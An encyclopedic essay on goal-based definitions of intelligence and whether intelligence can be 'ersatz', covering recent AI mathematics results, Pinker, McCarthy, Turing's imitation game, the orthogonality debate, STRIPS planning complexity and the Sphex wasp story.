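# Intelligence as Goal-Directed Planning, and Whether It Can Be Ersatz

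## What is being defined, and what is in dispute

Intelligence covers a family of abilities, including learning, reasoning, planning and solving problems, and psychologists have never agreed on one definition. Researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence (AI) commonly define it by what it does: an intelligent system uses information about the world to reach its goals despite obstacles. Evolutionary psychologists add that in humans this ability is a bundle of mechanisms, each suited to its own class of problems. Critics of this approach reply that a system could reach every goal anyone set for it and still have only ersatz intelligence, which passes for real intelligence but lacks one of its properties.

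### A proof and its critics

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*. The problem is to determine whether the equations engineers use to describe the flow of water and air can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for an answer since 2000. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the 166-page proof is technically correct.

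The Week's *Proof*, a digest of press comment, includes two different reactions to the news. Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal wrote that the technology is "getting much smarter". Sophia Chen wrote in Wired that the company had used "brute force", whereas mathematicians work by a deliberate method that others can follow. Chen does not call the result an imitation of intelligence. The mathematician Terence Tao comes closer to doing so, though he was writing about current AI tools in general, not this proof. He credits them with "artificial general cleverness" but declines to call it true intelligence. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* describes this cleverness as an ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised means, which may rely on chance, raw computing power or material in the training data.

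The charge of brute force is weak if it means that the agents tried possibilities until one worked. The Week reports that they needed 88 hours, and 10,000 agents working for 88 hours comes to about a century of agent time. That is a tiny fraction of the time needed to run through candidate proofs 166 pages long. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published, the psychologist Steven Pinker makes the general argument that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Multiplying the speed of a search by a constant therefore barely helps, and success depends on searching the tiny region where a right answer is likely to lie. The agents must therefore have had some way of telling promising steps from hopeless ones, or a good hint about where to start. Whether that counts as intelligence is still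 open.

A search-based explanation fits better where the answer is a single object that anyone can check. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra that mathematicians had not settled in almost 90 years. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who was unimpressed because there are a great many polynomials, and checking them all is hard for people but not for machines. Even in this case, there are infinitely many polynomials, so something had to guide the search.

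Some complaints about the Navier–Stokes proof have little to do with whether the system is intelligent. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof, but a brilliant person can also write an unreadable paper. The dispute over priority matters more to the question of intelligence. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had worked on the problem for about a year, say that OpenAI's proof drew on their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If Buckmaster and Alpöge are right, the problem was more familiar to the agents than the announcement suggested, and the proof is weaker evidence of intelligence on almost any definition.

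### Three claims that come apart

Arguments about a case like this one tend to run together three claims:

1. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals despite obstacles by using information about the world. This is the goal-based definition.
2. Human intelligence consists of many specialised mechanisms, each built for one class of problems. Call this the specialisation thesis.
3. A system can satisfy the goal-based definition without being intelligent. Call this the ersatz thesis.

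These three claims differ in kind. The goal-based definition is a proposal about how to use a concept. The specialisation thesis is a hypothesis about one species, and experiments could refute it. The ersatz thesis is incomplete until its proponent says what property ersatz intelligence lacks, which might be understanding, the right kind of inner process, or goals of its own.

Someone can accept the goal-based definition but reject the specialisation thesis, by supposing that people pursue all their goals with one general learning mechanism. Pinker accepts both. He defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment" and regards it as a collection of mechanisms. His position does not require the ersatz thesis. In 2022 he granted that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, was superb at its built-in goal of extrapolating text, but he objected that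 human language serves a different goal, expressing and perceiving intentions.

The specialisation thesis can also be held on its own. A psychologist might find that the mind has separate mechanisms for recognising faces, parsing sentences and finding the way home, and still reserve the word "intelligence" for conscious understanding. The best-known defender of the ersatz thesis is the philosopher John Searle. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) cites his Chinese Room argument of 1980 for the view that a program can pass a test of conversation without being intelligent. That view does not depend on how many mechanisms the human mind contains.

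If the goal-based definition means that anything that reaches goals in the right way is intelligent, it contradicts the ersatz thesis, which denies this. The two are compatible only under a weaker reading, in which reaching goals is necessary for intelligence, or good evidence of it, but not sufficient. Authors do not always make clear which reading they intend.

A comparison by the mathematician Eugenia Cheng illustrates the dispute between the two readings. She was writing about whether a claimed AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have yet to verify, counts as mathematics. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her view that it is like flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a fine achievement in helicopter technology that has nothing to do with mountaineering. Mountaineering is partly a matter of how one gets to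 the top, but a helicopter that reaches the summit has succeeded as transport. Defenders of the goal-based definition think of intelligence roughly as transport, while defenders of the ersatz thesis think of it as mountaineering.

The specialisation thesis is logically separate from this question but bears on it. Tao withholds the word "intelligence" partly because AI tools rely on a mixture of improvised methods. If evolutionary psychologists are right, people also rely on a mixture of methods, so a mixture cannot by itself disqualify a machine. The parallel is not exact, since natural selection has tested evolved mechanisms over many generations and nobody has tested improvised tricks in that way. However, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby do not regard improvising as a defect. They distinguish "dedicated intelligence", which is being well designed to solve a fixed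 set of problems, from "improvisational intelligence", which is the ability to improvise solutions to new ones.

### Goals, domains, agents and language models

A goal is an outcome that a system works towards. For OpenAI's agents it was a valid proof, and people at the company chose it. A constraint is a limit on the time, resources, knowledge or permitted actions a system has for reaching its goal. The agents could not assume what they were supposed to prove, and they had finite computing power. A domain is a class of problems that share subject matter and structure, such as navigation, grammar or social exchange. How many domains a system can handle is separate from how well it does in any one of them.

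An agent, in the broad sense, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal, so a person, a frog and a chess program can all be agents. AI companies use the word more narrowly, for a language model that works through a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Rapaport adopts a strict version of this definition, in which the network learns only to predict strings of characters or words, and he repeats the nickname "super-autocomplete". Developers now usually train their models further to follow instructions and solve problems, so the nickname describes the first stage of training better than the finished product. He also mentions the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's distinction between the network and the larger system that contains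 it. This distinction matters for the Navier–Stokes case because at least two things in it might be intelligent, the network and the arrangement of 10,000 agents built on top of it.

### Turing's replacement for the question

An operational definition defines a thing by the procedure that detects or measures it, as when a chemist defines acidity by the reading on a meter. Such definitions settle many disputes quickly, but the procedure can give a wrong result, and someone who has defined the thing by the procedure cannot describe that result as a mistake. Rapaport therefore treats what intelligence is and how anyone could recognise it as separate questions.

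In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposes his famous test for machine intelligence as a way to avoid defining "machine" and "think". He starts from the question "Can machines think?" and argues that if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of those words, we would have to answer it with an opinion poll, which he considers absurd. He later calls the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaces it with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then lets a machine take the man's part and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he restates the game so that the other player is a man and the machine is a digital computer with enough storage and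 speed and a suitable program.

The imitation game uses typed messages to exclude looks and voices, and questions can come from almost any field. In one of Turing's sample questions, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, answers 105621. The right answer is 105721. Whether or not Turing planted the error, it shows how far the imitation game is from the goal-based definition. A system that gives this answer has failed if its goal is correct arithmetic, but has done rather well if its goal is to pass for human, since, as Turing remarks, speed and accuracy at sums would give a machine away.

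Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called the objection very strong, but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine can play the imitation game well. Success in the game is then sufficient evidence of thinking, while failure is uninformative. Defenders of the ersatz thesis deny that success is sufficient. Pinker thinks that Turing replaced the problem of intelligence with the problem of fooling an observer, and that observers have proved easy to fool.

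Rapaport reads Turing more charitably, as describing how people come to judge that something is intelligent, without claiming to say what intelligence is. He sorts current opinion about language models into three groups. Some people think the models have passed Turing's test and infer that they are intelligent, others agree that they have passed but don't think this shows intelligence, and a third group denies that any model has passed. Better experiments could settle whether models have passed, once people agree on the rules, but not whether passing is enough to show intelligence.

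### Intelligence and *g*

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *g*, often called general intelligence, is the statistical factor that summarises those correlations, not intelligence itself. Pinker defends *g* as a measure of differences between people but denies that it is a mechanism. He compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful variable but does not explain how cars move. In a second exchange, which Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker also compares *g* to the overall ratings in a consumer magazine. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system too, but that correlation does not explain how engines work.

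If everyone in a population had exactly the same test scores, there would be no correlations between tests, and so no *g*, yet each person might be able to plan a journey or repair a roof.

Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, had argued to Pinker that *g* might measure something that would still make sense well beyond the human range, because it accounts for much of the variation in nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex. Pinker answered that *g* is probably a measure of general neural fitness, and that simple programs in the 1970s could already beat people at several parts of an IQ test but were no nearer to driving a car or curing cancer. His reply is convincing against reading a machine's test scores as if they were a person's, because scores that correlate among people need not correlate among machines. It is less convincing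 against the idea that some physical property behind *g*, such as the speed of neural transmission, could be increased far beyond its level in human brains. That is an empirical question that can't be settled from correlations among human test scores.

### Where the goal-based definition came from

The idea is older than computers. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890; 1918 printing), William James contrasts iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. The filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing is in the way, so a card covering the magnet stops them. Romeo keeps the same goal but can change his path, so he climbs the wall between him and Juliet. James took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means as the mark of mentality, though he knew that even a headless frog's reflexes can seem to meet that standard. Sixty years later, Turing left ends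 and means aside and asked only about conversation. Goals became central again in the mid-1950s, when cognitive psychology and AI developed together, partly through the same people. The 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave AI its name, rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, given a precise enough description. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who attended the workshop, wrote programs that searched for a route from a starting position to a goal, and offered them both as working machines and as theories of how people solve problems.

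## Attaining goals in the face of obstacles

Pinker's 2022 definition is a shortened version of the one in *How the Mind Works* (Pinker, 1997), which defines intelligence as the ability to "attain goals in the face of obstacles" by making decisions according to "rational (truth-obeying) rules". Pinker sets aside the other common meaning of the word, the aptitude that IQ tests try to measure, and asks what an alien would have to do to make us think it was intelligent. He takes his answer from the science-fiction writer David Alexander Smith, who told an interviewer that a good alien must act by some set of rules, even if we can't work out what they are, and must want something and pursue it despite obstacles.

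### Pinker's reasons for each clause

Pinker argues that the idea of intelligence is meaningless without a goal, because any behaviour is a perfect way of achieving something. By that standard, a toadstool is brilliant at staying where it is. He also borrows a joke from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn that rocks must be cleverer than cats, since a rock moves away when someone kicks it. Anyone who calls a creature intelligent must therefore have some idea of what it wants. Pinker mentions a difficulty with this but does not resolve it. An alien that walks into a tree may have wanted to, and an observer who picks the goal afterwards can make any creature look clever. Evidence about the goal has to come from something other than the behaviour being judged, such as what the creature does when someone moves the target or blocks its way.

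The truth clause requires decisions to reflect reality. Pinker imagines an alien that goes through the motions of chopping a tree while striking a rock or empty air. Cosmides and Tooby retell this in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* as a creature that wants to split a log but hacks at empty space. Another of Pinker's aliens sees three predators enter a cave and two leave, then walks in as if the cave were empty. The first alien is wrong about what is in front of it, while the second has seen enough to know that one predator is still inside but doesn't make the inference. Cosmides and Tooby read "truth-obeying" as covering rules that match reality at least statistically, so a doctor who prescribes a drug that cures nine patients in ten satisfies the clause even when the tenth patient dies.

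Finally, the creature must be able to reach the same goal in different ways, depending on the obstacles. In Pinker's example, a woman called Sally runs out of a building because she believes it is on fire and doesn't want to die. Smoke, a phone call or the sight of fire engines might have given her that belief. None of these would have sent her out if she had known that the smoke came from a muffin in the toaster, or if her children had been upstairs. Pinker uses the story against behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain actions by stimuli and rewards without mentioning beliefs or desires. Sally's beliefs and desires predict her actions well, while no list of stimuli does. In KurzweilAI's *How the Mind Works* (2001), the text of a lecture, he describes intelligence as the pursuit of goals through inference. Newell and Simon had already turned the idea into a procedure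 for building plans, which compares the present situation with the goal and applies operations that reduce the difference.

### McCarthy's definition and Pinker's restatement

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy (2007), a computer scientist who helped write the Dartmouth proposal, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Achieving goals also takes muscle, money and equipment, which the phrase "computational part" excludes. A weightlifter who can push a boulder aside and an engineer who can work out where to put a lever may be equally able to move it, but more of the engineer's ability comes from computation.

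McCarthy did not think he had a solid definition of intelligence that avoided comparison with people, because nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures deserved to be called intelligent. He thought intelligence came in kinds and degrees, and was willing to call programs "somewhat intelligent" if they performed impressively on tasks whose mechanisms researchers already understood. He comes close to rejecting the ersatz thesis outright in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), where he objects to his interviewer's suggestion that computers "imitate" intelligence. He says we relate intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them.

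McCarthy is less tolerant in his remarks on chess. He says that programs reached grandmaster level by substituting large amounts of computation for understanding, and he takes this as a sign that their designers had not understood how to play efficiently. He is criticizing how a program reaches its goal, which his one-line definition doesn't obviously allow. It does if computation counts as a limited resource, since a player who must examine millions of positions to find a good move would fail under a tighter limit.

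Pinker's 2022 definition replaces truth-obeying rules with the use of information, and obstacles with an environment. Using information, he explains, means performing computations that embody the laws governing the world, such as logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. Attaining a goal is shorthand for doing as well as possible on several goals that trade off against one another. In his basketball example, a strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that is smart under professional rules may be stupid under college rules. Including several goals makes the definition more realistic, but dropping obstacles makes it easier for simple devices to qualify as intelligent.

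### Filings, thermostats and missiles

James's contrast between iron filings and Romeo shows why a single success proves little, because an observer could not tell the two apart until something blocked the way. Similarly, James notes that air bubbles rising through water lodge under an upturned jar, but a frog under the jar explores until it finds the rim and comes up outside. The obstacle clause excludes the filings and the bubbles. The goal clause probably excludes them too, since only the direction in which the filings and bubbles move marks the magnet or the air as a goal.

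The obstacle clause is not enough by itself, however. A stream blocked by a dam rises until it spills over at the lowest point, and so reaches the sea by a different route. The truth clause excludes the stream, because nothing in the water carries information about where the sea is or uses such information to choose a route.

Experiments on frogs show that behavior can look purposeful with very little flexibility. James reports that if an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot, and that if the experimenter then amputates this foot, the frog often uses the left one. A mechanism could produce this switch by holding a second response in reserve and releasing it if the irritation continued, although the physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Henry Lewes thought that no mere trigger mechanism would do so, because an empty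 shotgun barrel does not set off the other barrel. Still, the frog has only one alternative, whereas Romeo's path, James writes, "may be modified indefinitely".

A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature by switching a furnace on and off. Cosmides and Tooby count its sensor, switch and connections as a computational system because they monitor the surroundings for a change and regulate something else in response. In *Deep Commonalities Between Life and Mind*, Pinker (2006) suggests an abstract account of "trying" that he meant for minds and genes but that also fits a thermostat. On this account, a system tries to bring about a state if it acts, detects the effect of its action on the world, and adjusts its next action to make that state more likely.

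A thermostat therefore passes the goal clause on this account, and it passes the truth clause in a thin sense, because its sensor registers the temperature. It fails the obstacle clause because it cannot switch to a different means. If someone opens a window, it only runs the furnace for longer. If an electrician connects it to an air conditioner by mistake, it keeps cooling a cold room. Pinker's 1997 definition therefore excludes it. The 2022 version seems to include it, unless a fixed link between a temperature and a switch is too simple to count as a computation that embodies the laws of the world.

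A heat-seeking missile does better because it turns when its target turns, so its path varies while its goal stays fixed. Cosmides and Tooby note that people do call accurate bombs intelligent. But a simple missile cannot get round a hill between it and an aircraft, though one with a map and some means of choosing a route might. The simple missile will also chase a flare, because steering towards heat is reliable only while nothing else nearby is hot. It therefore satisfies the truth and obstacle clauses of Pinker's definition only for the problems its designers anticipated. The designers also gave it its target, but the definition does not require a system to choose its own goals. Whether a machine's goals can be its own is a separate question.

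### Ability and success

Suppose a man picks shares by his children's birthdays and makes a fortune. He reached his goal against the odds, but the truth clause excludes him because birthdays carry no information about share prices. The word "ability" also excludes him, since he would probably lose his money if he tried again.

A rule that works but rests on a false belief is harder to classify. Villagers who avoid a marsh at dusk because they think spirits live there will catch less malaria. Their explanation is wrong, but the rule tracks a real regularity, so their caution is intelligent to a limited extent on the statistical reading of the truth clause. A better understanding would let them reach the same goal by means that their belief in spirits gives them no reason to try, such as draining the marsh or covering a water barrel where mosquitoes breed.

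A clever prisoner, unlike the lucky investor, is intelligent but doesn't reach her goal. She knows the guards' routine and has worked out how to pick the lock, but she has no tool, so she achieves no more than the fool in the next cell. If intelligence were success in reaching goals, the two would be equally intelligent, yet only she would escape if both had a piece of wire. The definition must therefore refer to ability, but in one ordinary sense neither prisoner is able to escape. McCarthy's definition handles this case better than Pinker's because it refers only to the computational part of the ability, and the clever prisoner lacks only the wire.

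The relevant ability is thus what a system would achieve across a range of circumstances, including some it never meets. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later built a formal measure on a similar idea. But nobody can observe what a system would have done in circumstances it never met. The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, discusses this problem in the case of locked-in syndrome, which leaves a conscious patient almost completely paralysed. He suggests using other evidence, such as whether the patient belongs to a type that typically behaves intelligently, or whether there are grounds to think that the dispositions to behave are still present but blocked. Judging by type works well for people but would be of little use with a one-off machine.

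### Can a goal be stupid?

Pinker and McCarthy both take the goal as given. Pinker, crediting the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, holds that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent in itself. Many people would object that a man who devotes his life and great ingenuity to counting grains of sand is not very intelligent. On Pinker's view, though, criticizing a goal requires a standard, which is usually another goal. For example, smoking is stupid for someone who wants to live to ninety.

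A goal that people call stupid is often a badly chosen step towards a sensible one. In his 2006 essay, Pinker gives the example of making coffee, which requires grinding beans, which may require a trip to the shop. Going to the shop with a full packet of beans in the cupboard is unintelligent because the trip is only a step towards making coffee, and the coffee can be made without it. The sand counter escapes this criticism only if he wants to count sand for its own sake and gives up nothing else he cares about, which is true of few people. Pinker says natural selection has given humans many goals, including comfort, pleasure, reputation, curiosity and the well-being of those they love. A human sand counter is therefore almost certainly neglecting several of his own, which may be why he seems stupid.

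Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this picture describes only one kind of intelligence. They call the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal "instrumental intelligence". They contrast it with "general intelligence", the kind humans have, which they expect to include an ability to reflect on goals and revise them. They use this distinction to criticize a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on a charitable reading. But they argue that the first requires general intelligence and the second holds only for instrumental intelligence,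 so the argument is invalid. Häggström (2021) grants in a reply that their version of the argument captures an important part of how many researchers think about the risk.

To support their view, Müller and Cannon say that someone brought up to care about counting sand or making paperclips could reconsider. One might defend the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence by claiming that intelligent agents cannot or do not reflect on their goals, never revise them, or revise them without acting on the result. Müller and Cannon answer that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

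The human examples do not give this argument enough support. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict, but Pinker already counts deciding which goal matters more as part of attaining goals. A person brought up to count sand could reconsider because she would also want company, comfort and the good opinion of others, but an agent whose only final goal was to count sand would have nothing to weigh against it. The orthogonality thesis also allows intelligent agents to reflect on their goals. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and an agent might examine its goal carefully and keep it.

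Reflection would rule that out only if it led agents away from some goals regardless of what they initially wanted. Some philosophers believe it would, because they think there are truths about what is worth pursuing that any sufficiently good reasoner could discover. If they are right, Hume's point fails and Pinker's truth clause makes judging goals part of intelligence. If there are no such truths, reflection is still valuable, but as a way of serving goals the agent already has.

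Müller and Cannon make a better point about the limits of instrumental intelligence. A chess program can play superbly without any information about the world beyond the board, but they suggest that an agent with superhuman abilities in the world would seem to need to understand other agents, including their intentions and ethical reflections. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that the agent must reflect on its own goals in the same way, since a con artist can understand his victim's conscience without sharing it.

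### High test scores and poor decisions

Cognitive scientists use the term "instrumental rationality" for reaching one's goals well. In *Rationality* (2021), Pinker defines rationality as the ability to use knowledge to attain goals, a definition that Quillette's *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World* (2021) praises for its clarity. This definition is almost the same as his definition of intelligence. But people who do well on intelligence tests can still make poor decisions, which is a problem if intelligence and rationality are the same thing.

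The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent much of his career documenting this gap. In 2008 he and Richard West published experiments that compared university students' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test that correlates strongly with IQ, with their tendency to make well-known errors. High scorers were about as likely as others to keep putting money into a failing project because they had already spent money on it, to be swayed by the wording of a choice, and to judge evidence by whether it favoured their own side. High scorers did better on some other problems, including several in logic and probability. University students vary less in ability than the whole population, which makes correlations harder to find, so the gap may be smaller than these experiments suggest.

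The results count against using test scores to measure intelligence in Pinker's sense. They are consistent with his definition, because by his standard someone who keeps spending on a hopeless project when she would rather have the money has acted unintelligently, whatever her SAT score. They give only limited support to the view that intelligence includes judging goals. The students reasoned badly about how to achieve their goals, but the experiments did not test whether those goals were worth having.

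### Describing the behaviour and leaving the mechanism open

Coelho Mollo separates intelligence from rationality and characterises it by behaviour alone. He notes that definitions from many fields mention some of the same features, and proposes that an intelligent system is one whose behaviour is often enough:

- **general**, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- **flexible**, meaning that it changes appropriately when circumstances are new, changed or uncertain;
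- **goal-directed**, meaning appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- **adaptive**, meaning that it changes appropriately in light of the system's past dealings with the world.

The words "often enough" exclude the lucky investor, since coincidence explains a few successes better than intelligence does. A thermostat lacks generality, and so does a missile, even if it follows its target well. Coelho Mollo allows that the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo may be rational within their games, but he does not count them as intelligent. He is stricter than McCarthy, who would probably have called them somewhat intelligent, and stricter than Cosmides and Tooby, whose dedicated intelligence requires only good design for a fixed set of problems. Part of the disagreement is verbal. Coelho Mollo uses "cognition" for the processes that guide behaviour in simpler systems,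 and he thinks that calling a bacterium slightly intelligent would add little to calling it cognitive. If bacteria turned out to show all four features often enough, he would accept that they were intelligent.

He leaves the mechanism open because a definition based on how human brains work would settle in advance whether an octopus or a computer could be intelligent. He wants a definition that applies regardless of species, origin (evolved or designed) or machinery. He finds it very plausible that different physical structures and internal organisations can produce intelligence, but treats this as a hypothesis that later evidence could overturn. In his view, researchers should first use behaviour to identify intelligent systems and then investigate how they work.

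He applies this method to the popular hypothesis that intelligence comes from computing with internal representations, states inside a system that stand for things outside it. He thinks the hypothesis is at best partly right. Very flexible behaviour may need representations that combine somewhat like words in a sentence, but finding one's way around may need only something like a map. Intelligent behaviour also depends on things outside the head, such as landmarks, written language and social conventions.

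All four features depend on what is appropriate, which depends largely on the system's goals, so someone still has to decide which goals a system "plausibly" has, and the problem of the toadstool returns. Requiring adaptivity also seems too strict in some cases. A person with severe amnesia, who cannot form lasting new memories, may still solve a difficult puzzle, and it would be odd to call her unintelligent because she will not learn from it. Pinker's definition avoids this problem because it does not mention learning.

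Coelho Mollo can fairly reply that his four features are symptoms of intelligence, not strict conditions for it, and that he expects them to give the wrong answer in unusual cases. But if the features are only symptoms, a system could in principle show all of them and still not be intelligent, which leaves room for the ersatz thesis.

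## Constructing a plan

A system that can reach one goal by several routes needs some way of finding them. It could try things until something works, repeat what has worked before, or plan. A plan is a sequence or scheme of actions that a system selects before acting because it predicts that they will lead to a goal. Neither Pinker's definition of intelligence nor McCarthy's mentions plans. Whether the definitions should include them depends on how much intelligent behaviour is possible without planning.

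The usual formal version of a planning problem comes from STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. A problem in this form consists of:

- a list of facts that can be true or false, such as "A is on the table" (a state of the world is a complete record of which facts are true);
- a set of actions, each with preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take the action, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false;
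- a start state;
- a goal, which is a set of facts that must hold at the end.

*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014) defines a plan as a series of actions that turns the start state into one where the goal holds. The preconditions of each action must hold when that action is taken. The goal need not describe the whole final state, since someone who wants A on top of B may not care where C ends up.

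This scheme assumes that the planner knows the start state completely, that every action has the effects given in its description, and that nothing else changes in the meantime. Few real tasks meet all three assumptions, but planning is hard even for those that do.

### Three blocks

Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The only action is to move one block onto another block or onto the table. Both the block being moved and any block it lands on must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of them. The table always has room.

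The General Problem Solver, which Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw wrote in 1957, tackled problems by means-ends analysis, their procedure for reducing the difference between the present state and the goal. If the preconditions of a chosen action don't hold, meeting them becomes a new subgoal. A simple version that finishes one part of the goal before starting the next would go like this:

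1. A is not on B. Moving A onto B would fix this, but A is not clear.
2. The new subgoal is to clear A, so C goes to the table.
3. A goes onto B, which completes the first part of the goal.
4. B is not on C. Moving B onto C would fix this, but B is no longer clear, because A is on it.
5. A goes back to the table, which undoes step 3.
6. B goes onto C.
7. A is not on B again, so A goes onto B.

This takes five moves, but three are enough. Starting with the other part of the goal takes seven, because B goes onto C while C is still on A. A planner that could not undo a finished subgoal would never build the tower. Computer scientists call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in the early 1970s.

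The shortest plan moves C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. It begins the first part of the goal, completes the second, and then finishes the first. Later planners can find this order without trial and error by checking which actions would interfere with each other. Moving A onto B covers B, so B has to move before A. Moving B onto C covers C, so C has to move before B.

The anomaly depends on the constraints. If a hand could lift B with A on top of it, the planner could complete the two parts of the goal one after the other in three moves.

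### Why a planner can't try everything

Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways: one with all three on the table, six with one block on another and the third on the table, and six with all three in a single tower. A person could easily check them all. Ten blocks have 58,941,091 arrangements, which a computer can check, but twenty have more than 300 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion arrangements a second would need about ten thousand years to check them all.

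Yet anyone can arrange twenty blocks without a computer. One way is to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, which never takes more than two moves per block. This plan may not be the shortest, but finding it takes almost no search, because we already know that a tower built in that order never has to be taken down.

Without such a trick, a planner needs a heuristic, a rule of thumb for judging which states are close to the goal. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (2012) mentions a popular one called *h*⁺, which solves a simplified version of the problem and uses the result as an estimate. In that version, actions never make any fact false, so a block that moves counts as being in both its old and new places.

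This works well on the three blocks. Of the three possible first moves, moving C to the table leaves an estimate of two further moves, while putting B on C or C on B leaves an estimate of three. Once all the blocks are on the table, putting B on C lowers the estimate to one, and no other move lowers it as far. A program that always picks the move with the lowest estimate therefore avoids the anomaly, even though the simplification ignores its cause, which is that one action can undo another. On larger problems the estimates can be misleading, and calculating them exactly can take a very long time, so practical planners approximate them.

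No known heuristic works on every problem, and probably none can. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means that a computer can decide it using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and that an efficient procedure can translate any other problem solvable within such a limit into a planning problem. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) explains that Bylander's proof encodes a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, as a set of STRIPS actions. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore give a fast method for every problem solvable within that memory limit. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

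A planner can need little memory and still take an enormous amount of time. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs has 1,048,575 moves, though the puzzle can be described in a few lines. Simpler actions don't necessarily make planning easier. The same 2026 paper shows that the problem is still PSPACE-complete if each action has a single effect and at most two preconditions, which refutes a conjecture of Bylander's.

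These results concern the worst case, and many planning programs work well in practice. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) reports Bylander's explanation that successful programs rely on analysis and algorithms specific to their domain. The rule about building from the bottom is a small example. Cosmides and Tooby argue from the same explosion of possibilities that evolved minds need specialised mechanisms. Pinker's point about searching for theories also applies to plans, so much of a planner's intelligence lies in which plans it leaves out of its search.

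### Habits, routines and the digger wasp

From the outside, habit can look just like planning. A woman who drives to work every morning reaches her goal by a long series of suitable actions, but she may not have chosen any of them that day. If she means to stop at the dentist on the way, she may forget and drive straight to the office. A habit is a response that a situation triggers because that response has worked in similar situations before. In a fixed routine, the sequence of actions comes from natural selection or an engineer.

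Psychologists can tell habits from goal-directed actions by changing the value of the outcome. In experiments that Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues began in the early 1980s, rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then made the food repellent by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. They later gave the rats the lever but no food, so the rats could not learn anything new from pressing it. Moderately trained rats pressed less, which suggests that they connected the lever with a food they no longer wanted. Rats with much more training tended to carry on pressing. Planning requires at least the sensitivity to outcomes that the moderately trained rats showed, although pressing a lever is hardly a plan.

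The most famous example of a routine that passes for planning comes from a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside to check the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and checks the burrow again. On one occasion this happened forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story well known, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. According to the ersatz thesis, the wasp does not understand what her inspection is for.

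Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the experiment in 1879, did repeat it forty times on one wasp, but when he tried it on another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and each day she stopped inspecting after four to seven repetitions. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source, a popular biology book of 1931, gives it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

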